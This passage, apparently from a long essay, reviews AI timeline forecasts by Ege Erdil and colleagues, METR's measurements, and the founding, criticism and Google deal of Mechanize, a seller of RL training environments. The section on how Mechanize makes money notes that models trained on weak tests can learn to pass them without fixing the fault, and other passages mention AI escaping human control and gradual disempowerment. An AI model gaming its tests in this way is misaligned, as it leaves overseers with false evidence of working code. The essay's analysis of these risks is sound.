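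The figures from 2025 and 2026 are not perfectly comparable, because METR had to change its tests. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, which was too short to measure the newest models. The 27-hour figure comes from new, harder tasks.

Erdil's main objection, that METR's tasks were tidier than real work, is still reasonable. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises people who treat a measure of software engineering as a forecast for office work in general. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress on several measures sped up at about the time reasoning models appeared in 2024, but warns that the same may not be true of tasks whose answers are hard to check. However, METR also finds improvement on tasks that are hard to score.

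Erdil had told Barnett that there was no clear trend in agency to extrapolate, and that a rapid trend on a trustworthy test of it would change his mind. Software tasks lasting 27 hours require a good deal of planning and correction, so he can no longer say there is no clear trend, though he could still argue that it covers only one kind of remote work.

### Faster research at Anthropic

METR also tested the claim that AI would speed up its own development. With access to Anthropic's internal data, it estimated in November 2026 that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues note in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. They calculate that AI alone sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

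Erdil had expected no substantial acceleration before AI could do a broad range of jobs. A 1.7-fold speed-up would contradict that, because AI in 2026 still could not do most of those jobs. A speed-up at the bottom of METR's range would be small enough to fit his view. Outsiders cannot easily narrow the range, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The same estimate is much weaker evidence about a software-only singularity, which Erdil gave a 10% chance in April 2025. That would require a tenfold speed-up in algorithms with little growth in computing power. METR estimated a twofold increase in overall progress at one company, and did not hold computing power fixed. The speed-up from AI assistance could level off at a modest size or keep growing until AI replaced researchers entirely.

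Patel argues that it will keep growing because AI research is unusually easy to check. Developers can measure, for example, how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and methods that improve such measures tend to help with many other tasks. The transformer was designed for translation but also proved useful for generating text and images. AI could therefore become very good at AI research while remaining a poor video editor, and then use that narrow skill to produce more general models. Cindy Wu objected on X that most of the difficulty lies in choosing measures that a model cannot game. If Wu is right, research depends on the kind of judgement that Erdil expects to be hard to automate.

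Lifland and his co-authors, including Kokotajlo, gave METR's estimate great weight. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. They mean AI so capable that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than lose it. Before the estimate, even Kokotajlo, who expected such AI soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

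### Erdil's forecast in November 2026

Erdil, by then a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo again on 27 November 2026. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) said he had expected a sharper argument. Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produced AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. They agreed that either figure was high enough that governments needed a serious plan.

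Erdil traced the difference to disagreement about a software-only singularity. He thought the evidence for one was too weak to justify high confidence, and saw a 10 to 20% chance that within the next three years one would produce perhaps ten years of progress in six months. In April 2025 he had put the chance of a similar event at about 10% over ten years. Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027, and that weaknesses such as needing too much data would then disappear quickly.

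Patel also reports that Erdil's median for "full automation" was 2040, but his summary does not define the term. If it means remote work, Erdil's usual milestone, the date is five years earlier than the 2045 he gave Patel in April 2025. If it includes physical work, the change is larger. Either way, this is the third time since 2023 that Erdil has moved his median for automation earlier, which makes Barnett's question about updating all the way harder to dismiss.

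The change in Erdil's near-term odds may matter more than those five years. His median alone suggests lower odds for the next few years than he actually gives. A 20% chance within about two years is roughly 10% a year. If an intelligence explosion would soon lead to full automation, his median leaves another 30% for the years from 2029 to 2040, or about 4% a year for as long as neither has happened. He similarly told Barnett in 2025 that the next five years were the most likely five-year period for a breakthrough because computing power was growing so fast.

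Barnett, Besiroglu and Sevilla do not appear to have published new medians in 2026. Sevilla was due to discuss an intelligence explosion with Erdil, Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt at an October event. Patel (2026) advertised the event for the trading firm Jane Street in *Noam Brown*. Other forecasters have mostly moved to earlier dates, as Erdil did. In FutureSearch's comparison, everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 chose an earlier date, although several had chosen later ones during 2025.

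Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all underestimated it. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly overestimated it, and only slightly. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that models will improve slowly over the next year, but it is less helpful for judging a median of 2040, which no result from 2026 can confirm or refute.

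Erdil's predictions for 2027 are easier to check. He expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, and that can control robots to do simple chores such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that same year. In March 2025, Erdil told Barnett that competence at unfamiliar games would change his mind more than revenue growth. Since he now expects that competence within a year, his median of 2040 should already account for it, and failure would be more informative than success.

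## The founding of Mechanize and the objections to it

In April 2025, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil announced that they had started Mechanize. The company would build simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data to enable "the full automation of the economy", which the founders hoped to achieve as soon as possible. In their announcement, which Mowshowitz reproduces, they said that AI models were unreliable, struggled to act independently and could not carry out long plans "without going off the rails". Mechanize was an attempt to fix these weaknesses, and Erdil and Besiroglu gave much the same ones as reasons for long timelines.

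The founders put wages at about $18 trillion a year in the US and $60 trillion worldwide, and called the potential market "absurdly large". Erdil's estimate for jobs that people can do from home was only $20 trillion. The other two-thirds of the advertised market is mostly work that is partly physical, which AI cannot learn in a simulated office.

The backers included Nat Friedman, a former head of the code-hosting company GitHub; his investment partner Daniel Gross; Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe; and Patel. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, also invested. The list of investors on Mechanize's website later omitted Dean.

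### How the company makes money

Mechanize sells RL environments to leading AI companies, which use them to train their models. An RL environment is a simulated task with automatic grading. On its website, Mechanize gives the example of debugging an application. The model receives the faulty program and tries to repair it, and a grader scores the result, for instance by running tests the model has not seen. The AI company has the model make many attempts and adjusts it so that the methods that led to high scores become more likely. If the tests are weak, the model can learn to pass them without fixing the fault.

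The tasks can be large. 智东西's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026), a Chinese technology report, describes GBA Eval, a test Mechanize released in May 2026. It gives an AI agent 24 hours to write a program from scratch that imitates the Game Boy Advance, a handheld games console. The task is hard but fairly easy to grade, because the program's behavior can be compared with the real console's.

In its announcement, Mechanize had promised more ambitious tasks that lack clear criteria for success and require a model to work with others and change its priorities when something goes wrong. Software engineering was a sensible place to start, but automatic grading works best there, so success would not show that the same method can teach a model to manage a team or deal with an unhappy client.

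### The founders' case for automating everything

The founders expected full automation to bring "vast abundance", higher living standards and goods nobody has yet imagined. They thought most of this would come from ordinary labour, not from a few brilliant AI scientists. *Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress*, an essay on Mechanize's website, applies the idea to health in its title.

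The $60 trillion that Mechanize called a market is also the income of the world's workers. In reply to the announcement, Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said that automating most labour would be a prize for companies and "a huge loss for most humans". Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that the founders had no answer to gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as the economy and governments stop needing them. Workers can bargain because others need their work. If machines did all of it, people would depend on whatever property and political power they still had. Mechanize did not explain in its announcement how the abundance it described would reach them.

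The founders also rejected the usual arguments that AI might kill everyone. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that their critics had no standard argument for them to answer, so they responded to the nearest thing to one, the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They said the book lacked the evidence needed to support its title. They expected safety research to work and did not claim it was unnecessary.

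It is fair to ask people who are nearly certain of disaster for evidence, but objecting to Mechanize requires much less certainty. A 5% chance of catastrophe would be a strong reason not to hurry, and gradual disempowerment could happen even if every AI did what its owner wanted.

Some of the disagreement is about values. After the interview with Patel, Mowshowitz concluded that Besiroglu and Erdil were happy to hand AIs control of nearly all resources and of the future. Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, accused the founders of believing that AIs deserve moral concern simply because they have goals, and so of not minding much if AIs replaced humanity. Both descriptions come from opponents, but if they are roughly right, better evidence about whether people can control AI would not settle the dispute, because the founders would see less harm in losing control.

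### Whether anyone can steer technology

The founders' most general defence was that full automation will happen whatever they do. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argued that companies will inevitably build AI that replaces workers, because it will be far more useful than AI that assists them. They wrote that the only real choice is whether to hasten this or "wait for others to initiate it". They claimed more broadly that humanity tends to develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order. Erdil had made a similar point to Barnett about the invention of calculus.

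Luke Drago, who co-founded the AI company Workshop Labs, replied in *Technocalvinism* that people can choose which technologies to develop first. He summarised the message of the essay he was answering as "you can't beat them, so you might as well join them".

Even if the founders are right about where technology is heading, the date still matters. Most people who worry about AI risk want more time to make AI safe, and the essay treats the speed of automation as something people can choose. A ten-year delay would be worth a great deal to them even if full automation were certain to follow. The details matter too, since two societies that both automate all work could differ in how widely they share the proceeds.

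Erdil's later remarks fit poorly with the essay because they allow for a global treaty, which would be an attempt to steer AI. Patel reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed in their November 2026 discussion that the US should stop antagonising China if such a treaty might be needed to make superintelligence go well.

### Why shorten a timeline you think is long?

Erdil expected remote work to be fully automated in about 2045, and then started a company to bring that about sooner. These are consistent, because a forecast is a judgement about what will probably happen, given what everyone, including the forecaster, is likely to do. A forecaster can still think it would be better for it to happen sooner.

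A long timeline can even make trying to speed up automation more attractive. Someone who expects full automation in 20 years might bring it forward by a decade and may still think there will be time to correct mistakes, while someone who expects it in two years can gain two years at most. Erdil also believed that AI lacked agency largely because nobody had the right training data, so he had a specific problem to work on.

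Mowshowitz thought that founding Mechanize made sense given what the founders believed, but that their beliefs were wrong. Automating everyday work could make life better without much danger if superintelligence is far off, but it leaves less time to prepare if superintelligence is close. Erdil gave full automation of remote work a 30% chance within ten years, so he could not rule out the dangerous case. His confidence in the project had to rest partly on his view that AI would be safe even if it came early.

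### Would Mechanize speed up dangerous AI?

Adam Scholl, replying to the announcement on X, called the company's goal "one of the most harmful possible aims to pursue". Aguirre saw Mechanize as another entrant in the race to AGI.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, was more welcoming. He wanted companies to build specialised AI instead of general superintelligence, and thought automating particular jobs was a step in that direction. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, answered that Mechanize's was one of the least specialised AI products he had ever heard a company pitch. An AI that can plan for weeks, work with others and recover from setbacks could use those skills in almost any job. Ngo also expected autonomy to be the last part of AGI to arrive, so he thought work on it would bring AGI closer than most other work.

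Ngo has the stronger argument here, partly because of the founders' own views. Erdil thought AI research was about as hard to automate as remote work in general, so AI that could do all remote work could also do AI research and might set off an intelligence explosion. Mechanize also started with software engineering, which is a large part of what AI researchers do. Mowshowitz called data for automating jobs a "dual use" technology, since it could make AI both more useful in ordinary work and more capable in general.

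The founders' defenders also replied that one start-up changes little. Many young companies announce huge ambitions and fail, and large companies such as Tesla and Alphabet were already trying to automate work. This reply was reasonable in April 2025, when Mechanize had a website and a plan, but it fits poorly with the founders' aim of hastening automation. By their own figures, bringing full automation forward by a single day would provide about $160 billion worth of work ($60 trillion divided by 365). It would be hard for them to claim that benefit while dismissing the same acceleration as too small to do harm.

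### Money and trust given for safety

Many critics were angrier about the founders' background at Epoch than about what the company might achieve. Epoch's largest funder had made its first grant to Epoch under a programme on risks from advanced AI, and Epoch had sought donors and staff among people worried about those risks. Ngo found it "particularly jarring" that people who had built public tools for evaluating AI were now using that experience to speed up its development.

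Besiroglu told Ngo that the founders had never been part of the AI safety community. Tao Lin, who had talked to all three over several years, agreed that they discussed safety in good faith but never seemed opposed to faster progress. "I don't feel betrayed," Lin wrote. Ngo softened his criticism a little but still thought they had benefited from the community. Barnett in particular had been open about his doubts, so a funder who asked could have learned of them.

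Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought Epoch had given a different impression. He quoted Sevilla, Epoch's director, who had written three months earlier that he took AI risks seriously and thought they were "worth investigating and preparing for". That statement was not a promise to slow AI down or to prevent employees from leaving to speed it up.

In February 2023 Epoch was raising money to cover its work until September 2025, and Sevilla's views changed during those years. Some critics asked whether an organisation in that position should offer to return the donations it has not spent. That would be reasonable if the donors had paid for advocacy, but Epoch had offered research, and people who feared AI used it. Sevilla pointed out that *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which AI soon escapes human control, relied heavily on Epoch's work. The main funder evidently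 still valued that work, since it gave Epoch much more money 18 months after Mechanize launched.

### Epoch's benchmarks and reputation

Habryka also wondered whether Mechanize would have to pay Epoch to use its benchmarks, and other critics presumed that the company was already building on them. Neither remark is evidence that Mechanize used them. The mathematics problems in FrontierMath would be of little direct use in simulating office work. The founders did take what they had learned about testing AI with them, as employees who change jobs usually do.

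Epoch reposted the launch announcement and wished the founders well, which some readers took as an endorsement. Besiroglu's past at Epoch also helped to establish his credentials. The Chinese outlet 鞭牛士Bianews introduced him as a co-founder of Epoch in its report on the company, *谷歌可能以超15亿美元价格收购AI编码代理公司Mechanize* (2026). That description is accurate, but it does not show that Epoch supported the company or shared in its profits.

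Another worry is that the founders had a financial interest in their forecasts. Mechanize would do better if AI companies believed that agency was the main missing ability and that most of the money would come from automating ordinary work. But the founders held both views before they had a product to sell, and Erdil's long timeline was public by 2023. Barnett called the company "a big bet" on their view of where AI's value would come from, which suggests that they believed it.

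The danger is greater for later forecasts, because founders have a lot to lose by changing their minds about the premise of their own company. One commenter replying to Kulveit's criticism said that the founders had held similar views about AI replacing people well before Mechanize. Another pointed to an older comment in which Barnett made much the same prediction but seemed less pleased about it. Attitudes can change for many reasons, so this is weak evidence that money changed his. It is still sensible to give more weight to the founders' arguments and data after April 2025 than to their bare estimates.

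### Sevilla's response

Sevilla stayed at Epoch, but his defence of the founders drew nearly as much criticism as the company. "On net I support faster development of AI," he wrote, so that people could benefit from it earlier. He said he had helped start Epoch to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and had become more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. He was worried about concentration of power and gradual disempowerment, but not very worried about a violent AI takeover. Kulveit thought Mechanize's goal would lead to gradual disempowerment.

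His most controversial remarks were about his family. "I selfishly care about me, my friends and family benefitting from AI," he wrote on X. He added that it might matter a great deal for some of his older relatives whether explosive growth came in 10 years or in 20. He also said he would not accept a 100-year delay that cut the risk of AI being bad for the world from 15% to 1%, because everyone he knew would probably be dead by then. He would seriously consider the delay if it cut the risk by a factor of 100. He did not think anyone was likely to face such a choice.

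The numbers are best read as a rough expression of how much he cared about people alive today. A hundredfold reduction would cut the risk from 15% to 0.15%, less than one percentage point lower than under the offer he refused.

Critics replied that someone whose work affects everyone should not favour his own relatives, just as a politician should not write laws to suit his mother. The comparison is only partly fair, because Sevilla could not speed up AI for his family alone, and other people his relatives' age would benefit just as much. But faster progress favours older people, who may not live to see the results of slower progress, over younger people and future generations, who would bear more of the risk. Many people would make that trade to some degree. Sevilla's critics objected to how far he would go, and many of them also thought the risk was much higher than he did.

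Sevilla stressed that these were his own opinions and that Epoch's staff held "a plurality of views". He rejected the suggestion that he worked there for selfish reasons, saying he had passed up opportunities at major AI companies because he thought Epoch did more good. Epoch's forecasts should be judged on their data and methods, but a director's views can influence which questions an organisation studies.

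### The Google deal

Mechanize raised $9.1 million in April 2026 at a valuation of $500 million, according to 智东西. Four months later, Business Insider reported that Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion with the company. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) attributes the report to four people familiar with the talks. Google would hire some of Mechanize's staff and license some of its technology. The licence would not be exclusive, so Mechanize could keep selling to others. Both companies declined to comment.

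Dina (2026), in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*, presents the deal as a way for Google to catch up in AI coding. At $1.5 billion, the deal would have cost about $43 million per employee. Google had made similar arrangements with the start-ups Character AI and Windsurf. Hiring a start-up's people and licensing its technology can avoid the competition review that a full takeover might bring.

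In September, the Chinese technology site IT之家 relayed Business Insider's follow-up report in *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026). Besiroglu and more than ten of Mechanize's engineers had joined Google DeepMind in August. Guive Assadi had become chief executive of Mechanize, which was expected to continue its other business. IT之家 says the financial terms are public but gives only the $1.5 billion that Google had reportedly discussed, so the final price is uncertain.

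Erdil was also at Google DeepMind by November, though Patel does not say when he joined or whether he went as part of the deal. IT之家 says Mechanize lost its founding team, which suggests that Barnett left too, but it does not say where he went.

The deal weakens the reply that one start-up changes little. Mechanize's size was a poor guide to its influence, because it sold to companies that could use its work to train some of the world's most capable models. Google's interest suggests that at least one of them valued the work. Several of the people behind Mechanize now have access to far more computing power than a start-up could afford.

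It is much less clear how much sooner AI will automate work as a result. Google was trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, so the deal may do more to narrow their lead than to advance the best models. Google could also have hired other specialists or bought similar environments elsewhere. But a closer race could be dangerous, since a company with rivals just behind it has less time to test a model before releasing it.
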